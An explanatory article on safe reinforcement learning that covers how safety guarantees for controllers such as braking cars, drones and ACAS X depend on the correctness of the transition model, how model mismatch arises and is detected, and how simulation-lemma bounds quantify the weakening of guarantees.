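# Safe reinforcement learning when the training model is wrong: assumptions, broken guarantees, detection and response

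## What safe reinforcement learning guarantees, and on what conditions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and shifts towards behaviour that earns more. This procedure does not rule out dangerous actions, either while the agent explores or after training ends. The subfield of safe reinforcement learning adds safety constraints. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines the subfield's goal as maximizing cumulative reward while satisfying these constraints during training and deployment. The usual applications are self-driving cars, robots, drones and medical treatment.

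Engineers usually train such agents in a simulator or compute the safety limits from a simplified physical model. Any guarantee therefore applies first to that simulator or model, and carries over to a real car or robot only to the extent that it behaves the same way.

### The braking car as a decision problem

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its *state* is its speed and its distance from the obstacle. Its *actions* are the accelerations and decelerations available to it. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward* is a score for the result, which might be higher for short journeys and gentle braking.

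The designers assume that the brakes deliver a constant deceleration B of 8 m/s². At that rate, the car takes 2.5 seconds to stop from 20 m/s. Its average speed while braking is 10 m/s, so it travels 25 m. In general, the stopping distance from speed v is v²/2B. A safety filter is a component that changes a policy's action when a model predicts that the action would be unsafe. Here, the filter sits between the policy and the brakes and applies full braking when the obstacle is 30 m away, whatever action the policy chooses. The spare 5 m is a quarter of a second of travel at 20 m/s.

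The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a), and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight given to later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A designer who leaves brake temperature out of the state therefore assumes that ten hard stops in a row don't affect the eleventh. In these terms, a simulator is a program that generates the next state according to P.

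### A budget for expected cost

A constrained MDP adds a cost c(s, a), which the agent receives at each step alongside the reward. The task is then to maximize expected reward subject to expected discounted cost at most d:

maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

If the car's cost is 1 at a collision and 0 otherwise, a collision ends the drive, and γ = 1, then the expected cost equals the probability of a collision. Setting d = 0.001 therefore allows an average of one collision per thousand drives.

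Many algorithms enforce the budget d by putting a penalty weight λ on cost. They train the policy on the penalized reward r − λc, measure its total cost, and then raise λ if the total exceeds d or lower it if the total is below d. The cost is measured in simulated drives, so the result depends on the simulator's transition probabilities, P. The exact solution for small problems also depends on P. It uses linear programming to choose how often each state-action pair should occur, and P determines which frequencies are possible. Under a different P, the same policy visits different states and incurs a different cost.

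This guarantee is the weakest, even when the simulator is perfect. Learning algorithms often respect the budget only approximately. The budget also limits only an average, so a car that brakes early on most drives and too late on a few can satisfy the constraint exactly. Such variation can come from the best policy itself, which may be random in a constrained MDP, according to a 1999 result by Eitan Altman that Kushwaha and colleagues cite. Collision avoidance usually requires a limit that holds at every step, such as a minimum distance to the obstacle. Such limits are difficult to learn, and designers often impose them from outside the policy with a safety filter.

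### Shields and control barrier functions

A shield is a safety filter computed from a formal model and a formal safety specification. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) explains the computation with a drone that delivers parcels among buildings. The algorithm first marks every collision state. It then works backwards, marking each state from which the wind could force a collision no matter what the drone does, until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the safe set. The shield permits only actions that keep the drone inside that set under every wind the model contains. It can either give the policy a list of permitted actions before the policy chooses, or replace a forbidden action with a safe one afterwards. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) gives braking as a simple replacement.

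Absolute safety is often unattainable because some sequence of unlucky events always leads to a crash. A probabilistic shield permits an action if the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps stays below a threshold, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. Koenighofer and colleagues tested thresholds of 0, 3 and 5 per cent over 20 steps on a simulated drone that the wind displaced with 5 per cent probability. With the zero threshold, the drone flew all the way round a building. With the other two, it flew between the buildings, a little further from the walls than an unshielded drone. The shield does not count risks already taken, so a policy can take a permitted risk at every step and exceed the threshold over the whole trip.

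All of these guarantees assume that the transition model is correct. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield does not stop the agent from reaching it.

For continuous motion, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state some available action satisfies

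dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set h may fall quickly; at the boundary it may not fall at all. Their central theorem states that a suitably smooth controller which always picks such actions keeps the system in the safe set for good, provided it starts there. The filter solves a small optimization problem at each instant to find the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

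For the car, a natural choice is h = D − v²/(2B), where D is the distance to the obstacle and h is the gap left after a full stop. If the brakes deliver a deceleration u, then dh/dt = v(u/B − 1). At 30 m and 20 m/s, h is 5 m. With α(h) = h and time in seconds, the filter requires at least 6 m/s² of braking at that point, and the full 8 m/s² once h reaches zero. The running example's rule, full braking at 30 m, is a cruder version of this filter.

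The expression for dh/dt is derived from the assumed equations of motion. Ames and colleagues note that noise and modelling errors may push a real system out of the safe set, but that a controller obeying the inequality will drive it back. That recovery requires spare control power, which the car doesn't have. Full braking makes dh/dt exactly zero, so a car that has slipped to h = −3 m stays at −3 m and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The filter also has to know D and v. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, note that a control barrier function requires exact knowledge of the state, whereas real systems often have only noisy estimates.

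### Machine-checked proofs

A car under software control is a hybrid system: the software decides at discrete moments, and between decisions the car moves continuously according to differential equations. Logicians have developed a formal language for such systems, differential dynamic logic, and a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, with which a computer checks proofs in it. The typical theorem reads

`Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe`

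The formula means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies Init, it will be in a state that satisfies Safe after any number of cycles in which the controller acts and then the physics runs.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the form with a train at position x that must stop before a point e. The same formulas describe the car and its obstacle.

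- Init requires that the stopping distance fits into the gap: x + v²/2B ≤ e.
- Ctrl always allows braking at rate B. It allows acceleration at rate A only if x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e, which means that the train could accelerate for a whole control cycle of T seconds and still stop in time.
- Plant contains the physics: position changes at rate v and speed at rate a, for at most T seconds, and the train does not roll backwards.
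- Safe is x ≤ e.

The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every cycle preserves. Here the invariant is the condition in Init. For a car holding 20 m/s at a distance of 30 m, the test reduces to 20T + 25 ≤ 30, so the filter must check at least every quarter of a second. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) contains a KeYmaera X proof for this type of car controller. In one simulated run, the safety controller followed the ordinary driving commands for 4.15 seconds, then classified them as unsafe and braked at 5 m/s².

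A proof like this permits several actions in most states, and reinforcement learning can choose among them. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), proved that a learner restricted to the verified actions stays safe if the environment is "accurately modeled", meaning that every change of state after a permitted action is one the differential equations allow. They tested this on a simulated cruise control that follows another car. With the equations correct, the restricted policies crashed from none of 12,848 starting states. When the simulator also shifted the car's relative position by two units with 5 per cent probability, which the equations do not allow, between 3 and 7 starting states led to crashes. In a further test with a 50 per cent probability, 41 did. These counts are low, but the disturbance was small, and the theorem does not limit how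 many crashes can occur when the equations are wrong.

### The shared condition

Each of these results has the form "if the environment matches the model, then the system is safe", whether on average, with high probability or always. Training, computation or proof can establish that conditional statement, but not that the environment matches the model. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) write that "safety guarantees are always stated with respect to a model", and they describe the differential equations as often being the assumption about how the world behaves, from which the control rules follow. A more rigorous method does not remove the need for this assumption. Suppose a simulator and a machine-checked proof both assume that a car's brakes deliver 8 m/s². If the brakes deliver much less on a wet road, the policy trained in the simulator and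 the controller verified by the proof both lose their guarantees.

The model doesn't have to be exact, though. A designer can protect against every model in an uncertainty set, and domain randomization does something similar in training by varying the simulator's physical parameters. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), safety can hold even when the true dynamics are outside the set, as long as the worst outcome the model predicts is at least as bad as what really happens. For example, a model that assumes the car can brake at only 5 m/s² when the road allows 8 is wrong but still safe for stopping at the obstacle, although it makes the car brake earlier than necessary.

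These measures relax the condition but do not remove it. The filter in *LBA-CBF* (2026) uses recent prediction errors to rank a finite bank of candidate models, and its guarantee still depends on the bank being adequate. Designers also don't always know in which direction a model errs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) reports a test in which the filter's model erred on the cautious side, predicting that a safety score would drop sharply to about 0.5 while the real score stayed close to 1. The same paper warns that a wrong one-step prediction can also leave the filter unable to find a truly safe action.

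### Why designers simplify, and what goes wrong

The first obstacle to building a more accurate model is collecting the data. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) explains that methods that learn without a prior model need many more interactions with the environment, and that many of those interactions are dangerous. In Fulton and Platzer's cruise-control experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning without verified limits still crashed from 10,492 of the 12,848 starting states after 100,000 training steps, so that training could not be run on a public road.

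Shields are also limited by computation. Koenighofer and colleagues report that current methods can compute shields for models with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Engineers therefore remove features they consider irrelevant to safety, which in the drone example could include temperature and the delivery address. Pranger and Könighofer note that deriving such a reduced model can take considerable effort and expertise. It also takes judgement, and the guarantee does not account for any feature that engineers wrongly remove.

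Proof imposes the tightest restrictions. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) describes an attempt to verify the part of Autoware, an open-source driving system, that steers a car along a planned path. A direct model of this part contains trigonometric functions, which make its properties difficult to prove in KeYmaera X. Ishii therefore proved them for a simpler model, which describes the target's position relative to the car and replaces the detailed steering and speed rules with a free choice within limits. A run-time monitor then checked simulated Autoware runs against the simpler model. The software reached its target points to within roughly 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. The comparison supports the simplification for those runs, which all used one map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. Even the direct model is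 idealized, because its equations of motion include the car's wheelbase but no term for tyre grip.

A *design-deployment mismatch* is any difference between the environment a policy was designed for and the one it is used in. It comes in two forms.

A **parametric mismatch** means the model has the right form but a wrong parameter value. In the braking car example, this happens if rain lowers the available deceleration, B, below 8 m/s². The formula v²/2B still gives the stopping distance, and only B needs correcting.

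In a **structural mismatch**, the model lacks a variable, an object or an interaction. Suppose a second vehicle is following close behind. The state consists of the car's own speed and its distance to the obstacle, so no value of B can represent the second vehicle. Full braking at 30 m can work exactly as the model predicts and still cause a rear-end collision.

Much of the work on imperfect models deals with parametric errors. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their method estimates a range for each probability and narrows it as data arrive. If an action's estimated risk of reaching an unsafe state is 10 to 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a cautious shield blocks it. But any transition the designer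 left out has probability zero in every model within those ranges. Feng and colleagues' shields are more flexible because they can estimate unknown numbers in the train's response to commands, and even an unknown function such as the slope of the track at each point. The designer must still have included that number or function in the equations, which describe only one train.

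## Listing the assumptions built into a training environment

Engineers need a list of the assumptions behind a guarantee before they can judge whether it will hold outside the simulator. Some assumptions are easy to find because they are numbers in a configuration file, such as a car's braking rate of 8 m/s². Omissions are harder to find because a vehicle that nobody modelled doesn't appear in the code.

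One way to find omissions is to follow information around the control loop and ask at each stage what could differ in deployment. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into six stages: observations, the internal state built from them, prediction, evaluation of the options, execution, and feedback. The survey covers models learned from data, but a hand-written simulator has the same stages. In one hypothetical example, a robot approaches a hidden obstacle. Its internal state loses the obstacle's position, so the model predicts a clear path. The planner chooses that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. Checking only the equations of motion would miss both the lost position and the delay.

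The list should also record whether each failure would be parametric or structural, because the remedies differ. As a rough test, the engineer can refit the model's existing parameters to recorded drives and check the remaining prediction errors. If only sensor noise remains, the mismatch was parametric. If the errors still grow with something outside the state, such as the number of recent hard stops, the mismatch is structural because the model lacks a variable.

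### The body and its contact with the ground

Fixed friction is a parametric assumption. On a level road a car can brake at no more than about μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is 9.8 m/s². The assumed 8 m/s² therefore requires a μ of about 0.82. If μ is really 0.5, the car brakes at 4.9 m/s² and needs about 41 m to stop from 20 m/s. Measured deceleration reveals the error only when the car brakes hard enough to reach the limit of its grip. Braking at 2 m/s² gives the same reading whether μ is 0.82 or 0.5.

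Some simulators also treat bodies in contact as rigid. A legged robot's simulated foot stops at the surface, whereas a real foot may sink into mud. This failure is structural if the model has no variable for how far the foot sinks. It can be detected when the foot travels below the expected ground height, or when the contact force builds more slowly than the model predicts.

A reduced-order model is also a structural simplification, because it leaves out part of the body's motion. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) trains a policy on such a model of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors that moves sideways by tilting. The reduced model contains only position and velocity in a vertical plane, and treats the tilt angle as an action that takes effect at once. The full model adds the tilt angle and its rate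 of change, and a separate low-level controller takes time to rotate the drone to the angle the policy requests.

They prove that the full system stays safe up to a fixed time with probability at least

1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

Here δ is the violation probability allowed in training, and the last term is the loss from ignoring rotation. It depends on five quantities:

- e₀ is the initial gap between requested and actual tilt.
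- D is a limit on the total expected change in the requested tilt over the flight.
- α is the fraction of the gap that remains after each step.
- β is how much each change of request adds to the gap.
- L is how strongly a tilt error alters the drone's next position and velocity.

The loss grows as the controller responds more slowly, and is five times as large at α = 0.9 as at α = 0.5. A policy that keeps changing its request during a long flight increases D and can push the bound below zero, where it no longer guarantees anything.

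In the experiment, the drone had to reach a point on the edge of the permitted region, so any sideways overshoot was a violation. Rabiei and colleagues trained the policy with δ at 2.5 per cent, then ran it unchanged on the full model from 100 starting conditions for each controller setting. Violations occurred only when the controller was both slow (a natural frequency of 5 rad/s or less) and poorly damped (a damping ratio of 0.6 or less). The average gap between requested and actual tilt was also largest at those settings, so it is the obvious quantity to measure on a real drone. Both models use the same position equations and leave out wind and air resistance, so the result applies only to the error from omitting rotation.

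*Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026) uses a learned model of a reduced state instead of hand-written equations. Thousands of copies of the model run in parallel on one graphics processor, which makes training practical. The finished policy then controls the robot in Chrono, a full physics simulator, without changes. The paper treats this transfer as the decisive test, because a policy may earn high reward by exploiting the learned model's errors even when its measured prediction error is low. Wang and colleagues describe the same mechanism, in which optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

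### Actuators, delay and sensing

A simulator may apply each action in the same step the policy chooses it. Real brakes need time to build up pressure, and the software adds its own delay. If the model has no delay term, the failure is structural, but refitting at a single speed can hide it. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, the car needs 30 m to stop from 20 m/s. A model without delay reproduces that distance if the engineer lowers B to 6.7 m/s². From 10 m/s, however, the refitted model predicts 7.5 m, while the real car needs 8.75 m. Measuring the time between the brake command and the first deceleration directly is safer.

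A sensing error can be a wrong parameter, such as too little noise in a simulated sensor, or a structural gap, such as a simulator that gives the policy the true distance without simulating a measurement. Small errors matter. If the car travels at 22 m/s while its sensor reads 20 m/s, its stopping distance is 30.25 m, so full braking at 30 m comes too late. The measured distance to a stationary obstacle should shrink at the car's measured speed, so a disagreement between the two readings is a sign that one of them is wrong or that the obstacle is moving.

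### Other agents, other hazards and the passage of time

Simulated drivers and pedestrians often follow a script or a probability distribution. If they respond to the car faster than real people do, the error is parametric, and recorded reaction times will show it. If they cannot respond at all, the error is structural, and engineers can find it by comparing how people move when the car brakes with how they move when it doesn't.

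The designer also fixes how many hazards the environment can contain, and often assumes that they occur independently. Counting the objects detected around the car would reveal a missing hazard, which is a structural failure. Testing for independence requires comparing how often hazards occur separately and together. Suppose the road is wet on 10 per cent of drives and another vehicle follows closely on 20 per cent. If these hazards were independent, both would occur on 2 per cent of drives. If both occur on 6 per cent of the logged drives, they have a common cause or one affects the other. Correcting the model requires only a new joint probability if it already contains both hazards, but a new structure if it treats them in separate simulations.

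Training usually runs in episodes, and the simulator resets to a fresh starting state after each one. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a robot navigation task from a standard benchmark, ends each episode after 1,000 steps. Training with such resets leaves out heat, wear or damage that builds up from one episode to the next. This failure is structural and shows up as a measurement that drifts over successive runs. A related assumption is stationarity, meaning the transition probabilities stay the same over the system's working life. If tyre wear slowly lowers B, the failure is parametric, and monthly records of stopping distance would show it.

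### The decision model of ACAS X

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X, is a good example for such an inventory because its designers published the model and regulators accepted the system. It advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft, the intruder, mostly in the last minute before a possible collision. It succeeds TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which large aircraft must carry today. The designers of ACAS X wrote an MDP and solved it by dynamic programming instead of training a policy by trial and error, but the policy still depends on the transition model, just as a learned policy depends on its simulator.

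According to Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the version that issues climb and descent advisories has five state variables:

- the relative altitude of the two aircraft
- the aircraft's own vertical rate
- the intruder's vertical rate
- the previous advisory
- τ, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

The solver divides these variables into a grid. It starts at τ = 0, where a large penalty applies to collision states, and works backwards in time. For each state and advisory, it averages the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and stores the result in a table. Smaller penalties apply to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory, so the state has to include the previous advisory. In flight, the system looks up the current state and chooses the advisory with the best value.

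Every extra variable multiplies the size of the table, so τ saves space by replacing the intruder's range, bearing, heading and speed with one number. This works because a vertical advisory doesn't change the aircraft's horizontal motion. If both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, τ falls by one second per second, so a jump in the recorded τ shows that one of them has turned or changed speed.

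The model contains only one intruder. A second intruder would add another relative altitude, vertical rate and τ, making the table 8,000 times as large on a grid with 20 values per variable. Katz and colleagues write that most encounters involve one intruder, and when there are more, ACAS X combines separate one-intruder look-ups.

In the model, the intruder accelerates at random, with accelerations drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so the state does not need to include its flight plan or recent manoeuvres. Because of this assumption, when the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the table delays the alert until it is clearer whether the intruder will pass above or below. Waiting is sensible only if the intruder's motion is that uncertain. A wrong spread of accelerations would be a parametric error, but the error is structural if the intruder follows an air traffic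 controller's instructions. Radar tracks would show this as accelerations that persist in one direction or depend on the other aircraft. Katz and colleagues report that controllers' interventions often correlate the two aircraft's paths, and that the simulated encounters used for testing include this effect.

In the training environment, pilots respond after a random delay with a geometric distribution, so a pilot is equally likely to start responding at every step, however long the pilot has already waited. A fixed delay would require the state to include a timer. The average delay is a parameter that can be checked against recorded response times.

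The designers compute the table's values as if the state were known exactly, so sensor error doesn't enlarge the table either. In flight, the system keeps a weighted set of possible states and averages their table values before choosing an action.

### Überlingen and the assumptions of TCAS

TCAS uses hand-written rules that project both aircraft forward at constant velocity, then project the outcome of each possible advisory, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds with a constant vertical acceleration. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew receives an upward advisory and the other a downward one. Simulation studies estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and respond to its advisories.

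That last condition failed over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The pilots of one aircraft followed an instruction from air traffic control that conflicted with their TCAS advisory, and the two aircraft collided. Katz and colleagues name the system's fixed, one-track predictions as a factor in the accident. The mismatch was structural, because a larger delay in the model can represent a slow pilot but not one who manoeuvres against the advisory. The two aircraft receive opposite advisories, so a pilot who does this moves in the same direction as an intruder whose crew complies. The quantities to measure are how often crews follow advisories and which direction they move when they don't.

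A geometric delay in ACAS X covers very late pilot responses, but it doesn't by itself represent a pilot who manoeuvres against the advisory. ACAS X still benefits from feedback, because each new look-up uses the aircraft's actual vertical rates.

TCAS also illustrates a failure of stationarity. Its designers assumed the aircraft performance and traffic density of the 1990s, which was reasonable at the time. As traffic grew, TCAS issued many unnecessary alerts, especially near busy airports. The rising alert rate was the observable sign that these assumptions no longer held.

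### How benchmarks score several hazards at once

A cost function is an assumption about harm, and researchers often take it from a benchmark. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduced Safety Gym, in which a simulated robot performs tasks among circular danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects. In the paper's experiments, each time step has a cost of 1 if any unsafe contact occurs, "regardless of source", and 0 otherwise. The modified copy of the code in *CAL* (zifanwu, 2024) adds up the costs of all contacts, then replaces any positive total with 1. Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020) describes the same rule.

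This rule can understate the danger of combined hazards. Suppose a robot must either spend ten steps in one danger zone and then ten in another, or spend ten steps where two zones overlap. The first route counts as 20 dangerous steps and the second as 10, so training favours the overlap.

A policy trained under this rule can still learn to steer among many hazards. The Safety-Gymnasium task places 8 or 10 danger zones at random, depending on the difficulty level, and a route that avoids them all has the lowest possible cost. However, *AutoCost* (2023) reports that two standard methods failed to reach zero violations in Safety Gym even with a cost limit of zero.

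The policy cannot learn from the cost that two simultaneous contacts are worse than one, and it can learn little about this from the simulated physics. Danger zones have no physical effect, so driving through one never makes it harder to avoid a pillar. In zifanwu's copy, the moving objects circle in step with one another and do not react to the robot. The default distance sensor detects only the nearest object of each kind in each direction, so it misses a danger zone directly behind another.

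Designers have practical reasons for using 0-or-1 costs. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* recommends them because they are easier to specify, and warns that the usual penalty method can become unstable with several constraints. Learning the cost from examples doesn't necessarily restore the missing information. *TraCeS* (2025), for example, learns the cost from whole trajectories labeled only as safe or unsafe.

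Other cost conventions exist. Safety Gym can output a separate cost for each kind of object, which allows separate limits. In some tasks in *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a benchmark based on the video game Doom, the cost rises with the number of bystanders harmed. *Cost Function*, a documentation page from another safe reinforcement learning library, gives an example that adds separate amounts for different events. Adding costs is an improvement, but it treats two harms that happen together as no worse than the same two harms apart. If a second impact is more dangerous because the first has already damaged the car, the designer has to add a cost for the combination.

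### An assumption table for the braking car

The table below applies the inventory to the car that brakes fully 30 m from an obstacle. Engineers should test the assumptions in combination as well as individually, because errors in several of them use up the same 5 m of spare distance. A brake delay of 0.15 seconds alone gives a stopping distance of 28 m. A true speed of 21 m/s when the sensor reads 20 gives 27.6 m. With both errors, the car needs 30.7 m and hits the obstacle.

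| Assumption | Why designers make it | How it could fail | Type of mismatch | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking gives 8 m/s² | One number gives the stopping distance | Wet road, worn tyres | Parametric | Hard braking produces less than 8 m/s² |
| Brakes act at once | No need to model brake pressure | Hydraulic or software delay | Structural | Time gap between command and deceleration |
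| Earlier stops don't matter | State stays small; each episode starts afresh | Brakes overheat | Structural | Same command gives weaker braking after repeated stops |
| The road is level | No need for slope data | Downhill gradient | Structural | Tilt sensor reading; braking weaker than on the flat |
| Speed and distance readings are exact | The filter can use them directly | Calibration error, late detection | Structural | Measured distance doesn't shrink at the measured speed |
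| The obstacle is stationary | No need to predict its motion | It moves towards the car | Structural | Closing speed exceeds the car's own speed |
| Nothing follows the car | Two state variables are enough | Rear-end collision during full braking | Structural | Short gap or high closing speed behind the car |
| Hazards come one at a time | Designers can analyse each separately | Rain and a close follower coincide | Structural | Joint frequency in the logs is above zero |
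| Conditions stay the same over the years | One training run is enough | Wear, new tyres, denser traffic | Parametric if only B drifts | Stopping distances change from month to month |
| Any collision costs 1 | Easy to specify | A double impact does more harm | Structural | Crash records show worse injuries after double impacts |

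## Calculating how far a safety guarantee weakens when the model is wrong

A wrong model can weaken a guarantee gradually or end it at once. A limit on expected cost or on the probability of failure weakens gradually, because a small model error raises the true cost or probability only a little, and an engineer can calculate a higher limit that still holds. A guarantee that a collision never happens holds until the error exceeds the safety margin, after which it gives no assurance.

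### How much the expected cost can rise

For a trained policy, let V̂(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s in the simulator, and V(s) the same quantity in the real environment. The cost of each step is between 0 and c_max, so neither V̂(s) nor V(s) can exceed c_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = c_max/(1 − γ).

The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. If the chance of a skid after some action is 2 per cent in the simulator and 3 per cent on the real road, and the two agree otherwise, the distance is 0.01. Let ε be the largest such distance over all states and actions. Let P be the real transition probabilities under the policy and P̂ the simulated ones. The derivation takes five steps.

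1. The cost from a state is the immediate cost plus the discounted cost from the next state: V(s) = c(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′). The same equation holds for V̂ with P̂.
2. Subtracting one equation from the other and regrouping gives V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P(s′ | s)[V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V̂(s′).
3. The last sum is the effect of one wrong step. At worst, the error moves probability ε from a next state with no future cost to one with the maximum, c_max/(1 − γ). The sum therefore adds at most γ·ε·c_max/(1 − γ).
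4. The other sum is the effect of errors at later steps. If Δ is the largest gap V − V̂ in any state, this sum is at most γΔ.
5. Together, Δ ≤ γΔ + γ·ε·c_max/(1 − γ), which rearranges to Δ ≤ γ·ε·c_max/(1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from how much a single wrong step can weaken the guarantee, and the other from how many steps can go wrong.

Suppose γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and ε = 0.001. The real cost can then exceed the simulated cost by up to 0.99 × 0.001/0.0001 = 9.9. If a policy has a simulated cost of 20, the bound guarantees only that its real cost is at most 29.9, which could exceed a budget of 25. To guarantee that the policy stays within budget, the designers would have to train it down to a simulated cost of 15.1, or halve the model's error to about 0.0005.

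### Where the bound is too loose to guide a decision

Researchers call this result the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof counts a fresh error of ε at every step, even for runs that have already left the model's predictions. Over a long run, the counted errors add up to more than the total probability. They track the overlap between the real and simulated distributions instead. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − ε)ᵗ remains after t steps. For a model with the correct costs, this gives a smaller bound:

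c_max/(1 − γ) − c_max/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, where the total cost can never exceed 100.

| Model error ε | Rise allowed by the simulation lemma | Rise allowed by Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83 |

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches the bounds in the right-hand column, so nobody can tighten them without knowing more than ε. In terms of cost, a simulated car stays forever in a state with cost 0. At each step, the real car has probability ε of slipping into a state with a cost of 1 per step and no exit. With ε = 0.001, the simulated cost is 0 and the real cost is 9.0.

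Even the exact bound is therefore of little use once ε approaches 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it guarantees only that the cost rises by no more than half its maximum. Over the longer horizon given by γ = 0.999, an error of just 0.001 has the same effect. A bound that exceeds the budget also doesn't show that the policy is unsafe, because the calculation assumes that every error does as much harm as possible. For example, brakes that work better than the model predicts would increase ε just as much as brakes that work worse.

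*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how designers train the simulator rather than from further analysis of the gap. One option is to make the simulator accurate in the states the policy visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that replaces the largest error with the average error over the states and actions the policy encounters in the model, but adds a factor of 2 to the bound. Suppose the model has an error of 0.1 in states that make up 0.1 per cent of the policy's discounted visits, and is correct elsewhere. With γ = 0.99, the exact bound based on the largest error is 91, while the bound based on the average error of 0.0001 is about 2.

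### Measuring the error as a distance between states

Total variation distance suits models with a few distinct outcomes, but it is nearly useless for continuous motion. If a car brakes from 20 m/s for 0.1 seconds, a simulator that assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s² predicts a speed of 19.2 m/s. On a road that allows only 7 m/s², the real speed is 19.3 m/s. If both the simulator and the real braking are deterministic, the two distributions don't overlap, so their distance is 1, the maximum, even though the speeds differ by only 0.1 m/s.

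The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart the outcomes are. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. In the braking example it is about 0.1, if speed is in metres per second and the tiny difference in position is ignored. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use this distance to bound the real cost of a policy trained in many randomized simulators. Their Lemma 4.1 reads

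C(p\*) ≤ E[C(p̂_ξ)] + E[γ·L_C/(1 − γ) · D_W(p̂_ξ, p\*)(s, a)].

- C(p\*) is the policy's expected discounted cost under the real dynamics p\*.
- ξ is a set of simulator parameters, such as friction and mass, drawn at random. E[C(p̂_ξ)] is the average cost over these simulators, which ordinary training keeps within the budget.
- D_W(p̂_ξ, p\*)(s, a) is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states after action a in state s. The second average weights each state and action by how often the policy meets it in the simulator, with less weight on later steps.
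- L_C is a Lipschitz constant, meaning a limit on how much the expected future cost in the real environment can change per unit of distance between two states.
- γ/(1 − γ) adds up the discounted effect of errors over the whole run. It is 99 when γ = 0.99.

If the average distance is 0.01 and L_C is 5, the second term is 4.95, so a simulated cost of 20 gives a guaranteed limit of 24.95, just within the budget of 25. If L_C is 10, the term is 9.9 and the guaranteed limit is again 29.9, which exceeds the budget.

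Engineers can't measure either constant before deployment. D_W compares the simulator with the real dynamics, and L_C describes how costs change in the real environment under this particular policy. According to As and colleagues, estimating them requires data from the real system, but the policy has to be safe the first time it runs there. Their training method instead uses the disagreement among the randomized simulators, which is valid only if the real system is close to those simulators.

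L_C may not be finite. If a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at a fixed 8 m/s², the collision cost is 0 at a distance of 25 m and 1 at any shorter distance. Because the cost jumps at 25 m, no Lipschitz constant exists and the lemma doesn't apply. Random variation in braking would smooth the jump, but L_C could still be very large.

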